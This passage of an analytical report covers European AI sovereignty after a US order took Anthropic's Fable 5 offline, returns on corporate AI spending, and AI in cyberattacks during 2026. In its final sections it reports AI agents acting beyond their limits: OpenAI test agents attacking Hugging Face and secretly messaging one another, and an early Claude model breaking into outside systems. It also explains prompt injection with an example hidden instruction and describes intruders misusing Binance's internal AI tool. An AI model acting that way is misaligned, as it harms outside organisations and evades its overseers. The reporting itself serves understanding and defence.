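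The ministry describes the second task differently in German and English. In German, it promises a framework for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies. In English, in *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026), it promises a method for measuring the economic impact of such dependencies on businesses. The framework might rank a cloud contract as more dangerous than a chip order because a supplier can end the contract faster. The method would produce a figure in euros, which is useful to a finance director but could make a cheap, irreplaceable service look unimportant. The forum held a first event on the subject on 18 June, but the ministry gave no deadline for either task.

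The governments declined to tell companies what to buy, and large companies showed little interest in the definition. Cigref, an association of big French users of information technology, holds that only a state can have digital sovereignty, not a supplier or a private company. According to Fermigier, Cigref told CNLL that its members consider the Franco-German criteria irrelevant to them. In the *Joint Declaration on Digital Strategic Autonomy and European Sovereignty*, published by Agence Europe, Cigref and its Belgian, Dutch and German counterparts also called on governments to take full responsibility for sovereignty.

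### Governments as customers

Wildberger addressed part of this problem on 16 June, at a side event at the French foreign ministry, when he said European governments should help technology companies grow by becoming their early customers. "It is time to turn sovereignty into product," he said. According to the joint paper, most of Europe's digital companies have fewer than 250 employees and find it hard to expand. A government contract gives a small company steady income and a well-known customer to cite when selling to others. But public servants then have to use a product that may be worse than the American one, at least at first.

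France and Germany had already begun to do this through a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to put AI into public administration. The BMDS expects selected uses to be in service between 2026 and 2030, and Le Hénanff said the first examples were ready to show at VivaTech. Wildberger told the opening audience that Germany aimed to quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030 and was working on a sovereign cloud, but that government could not do all this alone.

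Private buyers are a larger market, and France has tried to persuade them too. Since 2023 the "Je choisis la French Tech" programme has encouraged large companies to buy from French startups. It had led to more than €2 billion in contracts by the time of the show, and the organisers planned to extend it across Europe. Fermigier cites a study commissioned by Cigref, which found that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on digital products and services from North American suppliers. The programme's contracts equal roughly a quarter of one percent of that spending over about three years, though the figures are not directly comparable because the programme covers only one country and includes more than digital services.

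President Emmanuel Macron went further than Wildberger and asked for a "European preference" at a reception at the Élysée Palace on 19 June. The guests included a Microsoft executive and the chief executive of the American software company ServiceNow. According to Fabrion, Macron presented the preference, together with more money for innovation, as a way to compete with the United States and China. Institutional investors had already committed €13 billion to the latest phase of a French scheme for financing technology companies. Macron was still pursuing the theme on 2 December, when his office published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

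German internet companies were wary of such a preference. Their association, eco (2026), welcomed the Franco-German criteria but opposed blanket rules on a supplier's country of origin, and said suppliers should be judged on whether they meet specific requirements. That is sensible for many purposes, since a Dutch cloud company can have worse security than an American one. But nationality was decisive on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the US government however well it protected its customers' data. A rule against suppliers that a foreign government can order to stop would avoid naming countries, but it would exclude mostly the same companies.

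Macron toured the exhibition, including the Indian pavilion, with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. In his speech, Modi said, "Technology can lead to progress only when it is democratized." He argued for inclusive and responsible AI, and Fabrion connects this with the French idea of a "third way" between the American and Chinese models. After meeting Modi on 18 June to discuss digital autonomy, Mensch said that India and the EU should each own and control the AI stack. Modi's remark on stage was about spreading the technology more widely. A country could also do that by negotiating access to other people's models, which is much less expensive than full ownership.

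### What buyers announced

Scaleway, the cloud company of the French telecoms group iliad, presented new customers at the show. Its announcement, *European Cloud & AI strategic autonomy moves from intent to action* (2026), lists the luxury group LVMH, the insurer MAIF, the newspaper group Ouest-France and the data-analysis company ChapsVision, and mentions Montpellier's university hospital. Scaleway gives no contract values or timetables.

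The Innovator presents these deals as a response to the US order, but some of the work clearly began earlier. Ouest-France's technology director describes several months of preparation, including trials, and LVMH almost certainly did not choose a cloud supplier in the six days after Anthropic's models went offline. The order made the announcements more newsworthy, but there is no evidence that it caused them.

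It is also unclear how much LVMH is moving. The Innovator writes that the group would switch its cloud service to Scaleway. Scaleway says only that LVMH chose it as part of a strategy to build a European cloud platform and gain more control over costs and technology. Franck Le Moal, LVMH's chief information officer, called control over data a strategic priority, but he also spoke of working with "the best players in each market". A year earlier, he had praised the data and AI platform that LVMH built with Google (Chaban, 2025, *How LVMH is using Google Cloud for its “quiet tech”*). Scaleway's announcement does not indicate that LVMH will close the Google platform. LVMH may well be adding a second supplier, which would still make it easier to leave the first.

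On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that ChapsVision would replace the American company Palantir as a software supplier to the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency. The agency uses the software to analyse large collections of documents, images, audio and other data. Lecornu said France "cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers".

The DGSI had used Palantir since 2016. It turned to the company after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when no French product could do the same job, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS* (2026). The agency's director said in 2018 that he wanted a French or European replacement. The state opened a tender at the start of the 2020s, cut nine candidates to three in 2023, and later dropped a joint venture between the French companies Atos and Thales, which had reportedly missed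 its deadlines. Theatrum Belli puts the whole programme's estimated cost at about €40 million, but the final cost of the change is not public.

The DGSI will probably need several years to replace Palantir. It renewed Palantir's contract in December 2025, and the contract runs until 2028, as the French MP Aurélien Saintoul notes in *Renouvellement du contrat de la DGSI à Palantir*. After Lecornu's announcement, Palantir said the contract "remains fully in force". The prime minister's office then said the agency would keep using Palantir's tools until ChapsVision's were ready, as Landauro (2026) reported in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*. If the agency finishes in 2028, about ten years will have passed since France's intelligence chief decided to replace this one supplier of one kind of software.

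Palantir also rejected the comparison with Anthropic. According to an online summary of a Le Monde report (2026), the company said its software for the DGSI runs on a closed network under French control, so the dispute over Fable 5 did not imply a risk of remote shutdown. If this is true, the DGSI, running an American product on its own machines, was less likely to lose service suddenly than a company that rented Fable 5. It would still have depended on Palantir for updates and repairs, and Lecornu had other reasons to want a French supplier for an intelligence service.

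ChapsVision will in turn put a "strategic share" of its cloud infrastructure on Scaleway (ChapsVision, 2026). ChapsVision's chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, said this guaranteed "a 100% European value chain". That is true only if the chain excludes hardware, because Scaleway, like other cloud companies, rents out NVIDIA chips.

Scaleway was trying to change this with VSORA, a Paris company that designs chips for inference, and ZML, which makes software for running AI models on different manufacturers' chips. The Île-de-France region, which includes Paris, supports the project. Scaleway agreed to install the first servers with VSORA's Jotunn8 processor and test them in production. ZML's software matters because much AI software depends on Nvidia's CUDA, and a new chip is of little use if customers have to rewrite their programs for it.

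The partners did not announce the number of chips, their price or a delivery date. ZML's chief executive, Steeve Morin, called the Jotunn8 "the best inference processor on the market today" in a statement carried by Data Centre Magazine, but he also spoke of what would happen "when the silicon is available". Scaleway more cautiously described the processor as an additional option alongside GPUs. VSORA has no factory and must pay another company to make its chips. The agreement could give a French designer its first large cloud customer, which is what Wildberger wanted governments to do for startups, but it did not reduce anyone's dependence on Nvidia in June 2026.

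### What would have kept working on 12 June

Fable 5 went offline at about 4 a.m. German time on Saturday 13 June. If programmers at a machine maker near Stuttgart used it as a coding agent, their requests would have failed on Monday morning. Whether the company could carry on would have depended on what it had arranged beforehand.

If it had followed DeSantis's advice, its data would be in Germany and it would have its own rules for who could use the model and for what. On Monday it would still have had both, but it would have lost Fable 5, because the order covered any foreign person anywhere, even one using a copy of the model in a Frankfurt data centre. Local storage protects a company against some other dangers, such as a breach of European data rules, but it does not affect whether a supplier is allowed to provide a model.

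A European cloud would not have saved Fable 5 either. If the company had kept its files and programs on Scaleway and sent requests from there to Anthropic, the files and programs would have stayed available, but the requests would have failed. Damien Lucas, Scaleway's chief executive, told The Innovator that its customers "will have access to the cloud no matter what happens". Even if he is right, that access does not include American models.

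A model from Mistral would have kept running because the order named only Anthropic's two models. Mistral offers to run its models on a customer's own premises, and to host heavier work inside the customer's country "for strategic autonomy", as Fortune (2026) reported from its June technology conference. Airbus chose a similar arrangement a month after the show, signing a multi-year agreement for Scaleway to host sensitive industrial and defence software and support AI tools developed with Mistral, as Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported in *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push*. Mistral's models were, however, weaker than the best American ones. The difference may be small for summarising maintenance reports, but it could determine whether an agent finishes a long programming task.

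The safest choice was an open-weight model on the company's own servers, because nobody outside the company can switch it off. The model's developer does not need to be European. Scaleway advertises that it was the first European sovereign cloud to offer GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The Chinese government could not withdraw such a model from a machine in Stuttgart, though using a Chinese model raises other worries, such as hidden biases or flaws.

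More simply, the company could have switched on Monday morning to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or one of OpenAI's models, which all stayed online throughout. The results would have been somewhat worse, but it would not have needed a new contract if its cloud provider offered several models. This is the best argument for DeSantis's position, because large American clouds are good at offering a choice of models. Switching would not help if Washington restricted every American frontier model at once.

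| Arrangement | From 13 June | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with data stored in Germany | Model stops | No loss of capability until the shutdown |
| Fable 5 called from a European cloud | Model stops, other software runs | Fewer cloud services to choose from |
| Opus 4.8 as a fallback | Model runs | Less capable than Fable 5, and still subject to US orders |
| Mistral model on a European cloud | Model runs | Less capable than the best American models |
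| Open-weight model in-house | Model runs | Probably less capable, plus servers and staff |

None of the arrangements that worked required European chips or electricity. The order covered two models, and chips already in Europe kept working. Gomez's and Mensch's plans for the lower layers would protect Europe against a ban on chip exports. Such a ban would do harm more slowly, as old chips wore out and European companies fell behind. That may be a good reason to build those layers, but a chip ban is a different danger from the one that made sovereignty so urgent that week.

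A rough calculation shows how much a company should pay for protection. The expected yearly loss from a shutdown is

*p* × *d* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of a shutdown in a given year, *d* is its length in days, and *L* is the loss per day. Say that the machine maker loses €20,000 for each day without a coding agent and sees a 10% chance each year of another shutdown lasting 18 days. These figures are invented, apart from the 18 days. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 18 × €20,000, or €36,000 a year. It would be worth paying an engineer for a few weeks to test a second model and keep the connection ready. If servers and staff for an in-house model cost €500,000 a year, they would not pay for themselves on these grounds even if a shutdown came every year, because each one would cost only €360,000.

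Most companies in this position should therefore use the best model they can get and keep another ready, preferably from a developer outside the United States. By the estimate IAPS cites, a company that relied only on a Chinese model would work about seven months behind the frontier all year, which is a lot to give up to avoid 18 days of disruption. A hospital, an intelligence agency or a power company might decide otherwise, because a single day's failure could do damage that has little to do with programmers' wages.

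But if the United States cut off all its frontier models for a year, the machine maker would lose €7.3 million, and a 10% risk of that would justify spending up to €730,000 a year. A contract for standby capacity might also fail, because thousands of other companies would be trying to use the same European data centres, and Mistral's 50 megawatts would not be enough for all of them. No single customer has a reason to pay for enough spare capacity for everyone, so this is a better case for public investment than most of those made at the show.

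### The objection that self-sufficiency costs too much

DeSantis's warning against rebuilding the entire stack in each nation is hard to rebut for France or Germany alone, because a chip factory, a memory industry and a frontier model developer would each need a far larger market than either country has. Mensch avoids part of the problem by planning for all of Europe, but the cost would still be large. The €655 million for AI that Lecornu announced the day before VivaTech was meant to spread the use of AI within the French state, through projects such as chatbots for public services, not to build these industries.

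Advocates reply that Europe is already paying, but to foreign suppliers. Their most striking figure is Fermigier's €264 billion a year. European companies get software and computing power for that money, and would have to pay a European supplier for them too, so it isn't wasted. But if a tenth of it moved to European suppliers, they would gain €26 billion a year in revenue, far more than any government had offered them in Paris. This is Mensch's argument about reinvestment, and it depends on customers accepting worse or more expensive products for some years until the investment pays off.

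The German state of Hessen (2026) uses Airbus as a precedent in a paper on digital sovereignty. Europe had fallen behind in aviation when a Franco-German consortium founded Airbus in 1970, but the company was a success by the 1990s at the latest. According to the paper, Europe could do the same in technology if it combined its industrial strengths, research and single market, and removed the differences between national rules.

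Airbus shows that a latecomer can catch up in an industry with enormous fixed costs, but it took about twenty years. Airliners sell for decades, whereas an AI model can be out of date within a year, so a European developer that matched Fable 5 in 2030 would probably have few customers for its model. Lucas, who sells European cloud services, is more optimistic. He told The French Tech Journal (2026) at the show that Europe was only one year behind in AI and that its biggest problem was how slowly it responded. A year is a long time in this market, but a one-year lag would be much less of a problem than the one Airbus faced.

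Airbus is also a poor example of self-sufficiency. Its first airliner, the A300, flew with American engines. The founders concentrated on what Europe could do well and bought the rest, and still gave Boeing's customers an alternative. The Future Society's researchers recommend that Europe take a similar approach to AI by deciding which layers it must control, which it can safely buy abroad, and where a limited investment would bring the most influence. *Building Europe's technological sovereignty* (Hullin, 2026) likewise argues that success does not depend on catching up with the United States or China. For a company that lost Fable 5, the first layers to secure would be a good open-weight model and enough data-centre capacity in Europe to run it, even on Nvidia's chips.

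## What companies at the show said about returns on AI

OpenAI's customers had begun to ask about return on investment. Thibault Sottiaux told Nolan that he gets many questions such as "I'm running all these agents, are they actually providing value for us?" Still, 87% of the executives in VivaTech's own survey planned to spend more on AI over the following year.

### How Schneider Electric picks its projects

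Philippe Rambach of Schneider Electric told Nolan he tries to avoid paying for AI that brings no return by being picky about pilots, the small trials a company runs before it commits to a tool. A pilot needs a defined business case, which sets out what the project will cost and what it should earn or save, and a way to expand to more sites. A tool that works well in one factory may save too little there to cover the cost of building it, but Schneider could reuse it across more than 160 factories.

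Rambach had also recently made AI training compulsory for all 160,000 employees. AI Magazine (2026) reports that Schneider treats this training as seriously as its courses on safety and corruption, and that the main skill it teaches is critical thinking. Rambach wants people to check the source of AI answers, because some are wrong or partly wrong. The training ranges from two-hour overviews to ten-hour in-depth courses, according to Energy Magazine (2026), and staff share useful prompts in a common library. To spread AI through the company, Schneider added AI expertise to the teams that already ran its digital projects, Rambach told Energy Magazine, rather than creating a new department.

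Training so many people is expensive even if the course is free. If everyone took only the two-hour overview, Schneider would give up 320,000 working hours, or €12.8 million at an assumed labour cost of €40 an hour. But it would recover that time if each employee then saved just two hours in total.

Rambach's rules are sensible, but there is little public evidence of what they have achieved. Energy Magazine describes the aim as AI that "moves the bottom line", but neither it nor AI Magazine nor Nolan gives a figure for what Schneider's projects have saved or how many pilots Rambach has turned down. Schneider also stands to gain from other companies' enthusiasm for AI, because it sells electrical equipment for data centres. Schneider Electric (2026) listed Rambach for a session at the show on AI's energy demand, a problem the company offers to help solve.

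### Where the 95% failure figure comes from

People who doubt that AI pays often quote the statistic that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that works on AI agents. Estrada (2025) popularized it in *Fortune* that August, writing that about 5% of pilots led to rapid revenue growth and most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss.

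The report's own numbers do not support that description. Of the organisations it covers, 60% had evaluated custom AI tools, which a company builds or buys for one particular job. Only 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had successfully put a tool into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot at all. As Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, pointed out, a quarter of those that did run one succeeded:

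5% ÷ 20% = 25%

MIT NANDA made the same mistake as the journalists, calling 95% the "failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". In its summary, it went further and claimed that 95% of organisations get "zero return". But the figure excludes general tools such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed. MIT NANDA excluded them because they mainly make individuals more productive and have no visible effect on a company's profits.

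The researchers counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. They did not check these opinions against company accounts. They also allowed little time, and *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (Penn, 2025) quotes the report's warning that six months may be too short to judge complex systems.

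The sample was also small. PPC Land describes interviews with people from 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's corrected figure, a quarter of the pilots, would also be only two or three out of roughly ten, so he goes too far in calling that success rate "very impressive".

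Wiblin also found that all four authors were working on AI agents, which the report recommends as the remedy. This gave them an incentive to conclude that existing tools were failing, though they may well believe in agents.

S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42%. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which is a lot but less than half.

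Even an accurate failure rate would be weak evidence about returns. Suppose a company runs ten pilots at €20,000 each, drops nine, and gains €1 million from the tenth. Its return is 400%, even though 90% of its pilots failed. Rambach's rules should lead companies to abandon some pilots, since a company that never drops one is probably not testing anything uncertain.

### What surveys of whole companies found

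The largest survey published before the show suggests that most companies had gained almost nothing from AI so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit the respondents in three of the countries, and staff checked their identities. While 69% of the companies used AI, 89% of the executives (91% in Germany) said it had made no difference to their company's productivity over the previous three years.

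Productivity here means sales per employee. The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%, and Yotzov and colleagues turned each answer into a number, counting a small rise as 2.5%, for example. The average was a gain of 0.29% over three years. Companies that don't use AI lower this average, but even if AI users accounted for the whole gain, their average would be only about 0.4%.

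Such a small gain is compatible with the experiments Yotzov and colleagues cite, in which AI made people much faster at tasks such as customer support and writing. If a tool cuts the time for a task by 30% and that task takes up 5% of a company's working hours, the company saves 1.5% of its hours. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by a further 1.4% over the next three years, or 0.9% in Germany.

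Time saved doesn't automatically become money, as Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found when they surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives over the same winter. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked what AI had done to revenue and to employment, and calculated a second figure from the answers:

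implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

A company that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer staff has an implied gain of 1.5%. The average implied gain was 0.6%, a third of what the executives reported when asked directly.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is mostly due to delay, because better quality and faster work may take a year or more to bring in revenue. The executives expected an implied gain of 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they said they had already made in 2025. That forecast is consistent with a delay, but it comes from the same people whose perceptions are in doubt, and they may have overestimated what AI did for them. The median company invested only about $2,000 in AI in 2025, and more than 40% invested nothing. Among those that did invest, the implied gain was between 0.8% and 1.5%, depending on the sector.

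European companies were also using AI lightly. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of euro area firms surveyed by the European Central Bank in the last quarter of 2025 made moderate or significant use of AI, while 33% used it rarely or as an experiment. Of the firms that didn't use it, 30% said it wasn't useful to them. In a later blog post based on the same survey of more than 5,000 firms, the ECB put the share of intensive users at only 7%.

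Three days after VivaTech closed, figures came out from a survey by the French public bank Bpifrance of the heads of 534 mid-sized companies. Marchandon (2026) reported them for Reuters in *French mid-sized firms adopt AI but see few gains, survey shows*. The survey found that 77% of the companies used generative AI, but only 17% of those users said it saved time. Among regular users, 23% saw gains, compared with 12% of occasional users. Of all the companies, 55% said weak demand was holding back their business. A tool that saves time might do little for revenue at a factory with too few orders.

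Two months earlier, Bpifrance had helped publish a much more positive account, *Les audacieux de l'IA* (2026), from the French investment firm Siparex. It presents 20 AI projects at small and mid-sized companies that Bpifrance and Siparex support, and describes productivity gains of 50% among software developers and projects that became profitable within months. Siparex chose these cases as examples for others to follow, so they show what a good project can do and don't contradict the survey, which is a better guide to what a typical company got.

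Regular users may do better because they use AI more, or because well-run companies adopt it sooner. Economists call the second explanation selection, and it makes AI look more profitable than it is. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms making significant use of AI were more likely to expect higher turnover, but this could also be selection. Calvino and Fontanelli, in *AI Users Are Not All Alike*, studied the problem in French companies, separating those that buy AI from those that develop their own. According to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), which summarises their evidence, AI users are more productive largely because they already were before they adopted it, except for companies that develop their own AI.

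This seems to conflict with MIT NANDA's claim that projects with outside partners succeed twice as often as internal ones. Both could be true, since a company might complete more projects with a supplier's help but gain more from the few it builds itself. But the French companies that develop AI have specialised skills that most others lack, so their results are weak evidence that an ordinary manufacturer should build its own.

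None of these surveys can rule out large returns from the agents that companies were buying in June 2026, because most of the answers date from the previous winter and the three-year period in the largest survey goes back to the first months of ChatGPT. But the surveys do suggest that Sottiaux's customers had good reason to ask their question.

### Cheaper models as an answer

Nolan reports that one of OpenAI's strategies was to control costs more tightly. Sottiaux said the company was making its models more efficient so that customers could do more with less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recently called the cost of AI for businesses a "huge issue", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic*. More efficient models lower customers' costs, but they don't help customers tell whether an agent does anything useful.

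Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, saw costs as a threat to the AI companies themselves. In his CNBC interview, which TechSpot quotes, he said that prices for AI services were rising while the cost of running them was not falling nearly fast enough. He said that all the companies were losing money and that investors were paying for most people's use. He predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices or cut costs.

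LeCun has a stake in this argument because AMI Labs, his $1 billion startup, is betting that the big laboratories' whole approach is wrong, as The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* points out. TechSpot supports his point with SpaceX's accounts, which show an operating loss of $2.5 billion for its AI business, including xAI, in the first quarter of 2026. But LeCun calls xAI "kind of a failure", so its losses are poor evidence about its stronger competitors.

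If LeCun is right about the subsidy, a company that works out its return at today's price may be relying on a discount that investors will not fund forever. A price rise would hurt more if the model's bill is large compared with the other costs of using it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company pays a clerk €40 an hour to match invoices with orders. Each invoice takes 12 minutes, which costs €8. The company is considering an AI agent that would do the same task for €0.60 per invoice. A clerk would check each result for 3 minutes, which costs €2, and redo 10% of the invoices by hand, which adds an average of €0.80. Each invoice would then cost €3.40, saving the company €4.60.

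It handles 1,000 invoices a month and would have to spend €60,000 to set the agent up. That is a realistic sum, since 70% of the projects Siparex describes needed between €15,000 and €100,000. The payback period is the time the savings take to cover it:

payback in months = set-up cost ÷ (tasks per month × saving per task)

€60,000 ÷ (1,000 × €4.60) ≈ 13 months

The return on investment depends on when the company calculates it. If the gain is the clerk's work that the company avoids, and the cost is set-up and running costs, the return is −40% after six months, −5% after a year and 36% after two years. A manager who judged the project after six months would see a heavy loss, although nothing had gone wrong.

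Scale matters as much as Rambach suggests. With 200 invoices a month, the same agent would take 65 months to pay for itself, and the company would probably have replaced it by then. With 5,000 a month, it would take less than three months.

The saving depends heavily on how long checking takes. If the clerk needs 8 minutes to check each result because the agent does not show where its figures came from, checking costs €5.33, the saving falls to €1.27, and payback takes about 47 months. At just under 10 minutes, the saving disappears and the agent never pays for itself.

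The company also has to use the time it saves. The agent frees almost 8 minutes of a clerk's time per invoice, worth €5.20. If only a third of that time leads to more revenue or lower wage costs, roughly the proportion in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the saving after paying for the model is €1.13 per invoice. Payback would then take 53 months, even with quick checks.

Sottiaux's answer helps little in this case. If OpenAI halved the cost of the model from €0.60 to €0.30, payback would fall from 13 months to just over 12, whereas halving the checking time would save more than two months. But some tasks use far more tokens. At an assumed €10 per million tokens, €0.60 buys 60,000 tokens, while an agent that searches long files and makes several attempts might use 400,000, costing €4. Halving that cost would shorten payback from 50 months to about 19, which could easily determine whether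 the company goes ahead.

| Case | Model | Checking | Redone by hand | Saving per task | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes of checking | €0.60 | €2.00 | €0.80 | €4.60 | 13 months |
| 8 minutes of checking | €0.60 | €5.33 | €0.80 | €1.27 | 47 months |
| Cheap model at half the cost | €0.30 | €2.00 | €0.80 | €4.90 | 12 months |
| Expensive model | €4.00 | €2.00 | €0.80 | €1.20 | 50 months |
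| Expensive model at half the cost | €2.00 | €2.00 | €0.80 | €3.20 | 19 months |

Token prices therefore matter when the cost of running the model is large compared with what the company saves on each task. This is most likely for agents that work on their own for a long time, the kind Sottiaux's customers were asking about. For short office tasks, people's time usually costs more than the model. In this example, one extra minute of checking costs €0.67, more than the model's entire cost.

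The effect of LeCun's price rise would also depend on the model. Doubling the price of the €0.60 model would lengthen payback only from 13 months to 15, but a 30% rise in the price of the €4 model would eliminate the saving.

A cheaper model can also cost more in the end. If the company switches to one that costs half as much, and the share of invoices it has to redo rises from 10% to 14%, it saves €0.30 on the model but spends another €0.32 on the clerk. Nolan writes that business customers still want the best models, and this may be why. A better model that needs only a minute of checking could be worth more than twice its price.

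If the company stopped checking, it would save the €2.80 per invoice that it spends on checking and redoing, but one result in ten would be wrong. It would lose money overall if the average mistake cost more than €28. Overpaying a supplier could easily cost more than that, while a clumsy sentence in an internal summary probably would not. Rambach's compulsory lessons in critical thinking therefore make most sense for work like processing invoices, and a company could reasonably let its staff skim internal summaries.

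## AI and cyberattacks, July to December 2026

At VivaTech, Peter DeSantis of Amazon expected AI to favour defenders in the long term but worried about the short term. Three weeks after the show closed, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test.

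There is less public evidence about how criminals and hostile states use AI. An AI company can read its agents' written reasoning after an incident, but the victim of an attack sees only the traces the attacker leaves, which rarely show whether an AI model helped.

### Criminals and states

In September, Google described an intruder who, after getting into a cloud system, used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* ("was AI used in the record theft?"), cites the case as a sign that attacks are getting faster. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much time AI saved without knowing how long a skilled team would have needed.

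This intruder was already inside the system and wanted credentials, and software patches do little to stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. The criminals Google caught in May, by contrast, had used AI to find an unknown software flaw.

Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, told the Oxford Union in early November that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day and that AI is helping the attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Roughly a week earlier, thieves had taken about $6.3 billion from Binance in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Zhao no longer runs Binance, but as its founder he has an obvious reason to stress how well equipped the attackers are.

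### What AI did in the Binance theft

The Binance theft took place on or about 29 October. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI and the US Secret Service identified the hacking group as TraderTraitor. Binance closed for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves.

Binance published its first account of the attack on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets (the software that holds customers' coins) tried to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team.

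One of them then posed as a project director on a real job site and invited a second engineer to interviews with the "HR representative" and "CEO" of a fake company. In September the engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code, which gave the attackers control of the engineer's computer. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers, and on 29 October they stole the money.

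Journalists disagreed about which step mattered most. Constantin (2026), in the headline *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, blames the interview. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the engineer's wish to write software by describing it to an AI. Constantin's headline is closer to Binance's account. The attackers learned from the June breach whom to approach, but Binance had already replaced the breached computer, and the same trick would have worked on someone looking for any other popular program.

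Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the hijacked internal tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements: a poisoned package manager (the fake Homebrew), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Security experts have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI, but few have asked what hackers could do with their victims' AI tools. Segal calls this the first large incident on the public record in which hackers used a victim's AI tools.

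His argument shows that the attackers could have managed without AI of their own, but not that they did. A model could have written the malicious code. The fake recruiter won the engineer's trust with a social media account full of personal photos and videos, a deception that Binance called more advanced than any it had seen. Landymore suggests that AI may have made the photos and videos, but nobody has shown this. The attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so the lack of evidence for AI is weak evidence that they didn't use it.

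Lee went further, writing the day before Binance published its account that AI hacking tools had very likely played a part, because the attackers had broken into one of the world's best exchanges. But TraderTraitor stole $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI isn't needed to explain the group's skill, so Segal's narrower claim about what was new is safer.

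The thieves moved the money so quickly that it could also look like the work of AI. They used about 12,000 wallets and made some 40,000 transactions within days, switching to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that Tom Robinson of the blockchain security firm Elliptic thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. Security experts estimated that companies and investigators had frozen about $3 billion, almost half the total, by 2 November.

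An internal AI tool is useful to an intruder because it already has permission to do things. Lee describes one way to exploit this, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction, such as "send the customer list to this address", in a document the AI is asked to summarise. The AI then carries it out as if it came from an employee. Binance's attackers had an easier start because they already controlled an employee's computer. In either case, the damage depends on what the company lets the tool do. Lee recommends separate permissions for reading and changing data, and for drafting and sending messages, along with a way to cut the tool off immediately.

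Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. Segal, who sells software that monitors video calls, makes two suggestions that cost almost nothing and don't require that software. The first is that engineers run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. The second is that companies promise not to punish staff who report a suspicious job interview, since reporting one means admitting to having looked for another job.

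Nothing on Segal's list is a software vulnerability of the kind Mythos Preview finds, so patching every such vulnerability would not have closed this route. Filters on public AI models might not have closed it either. Anthropic's hacking classifiers for its Fable 5 model are not meant to cover scams that don't involve malware, or general cryptocurrency crime, though separate classifiers block some of these. A friendly first message from a recruiter would not look like hacking on its own.

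### When AI companies' own agents attacked

Nolan's report from VivaTech doesn't mention that a model might attack an outside company without a criminal asking it to. This had already happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test, but Anthropic didn't find out until August.

**Hugging Face.** The fullest outside account of the July attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, the benchmark for writing exploits. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

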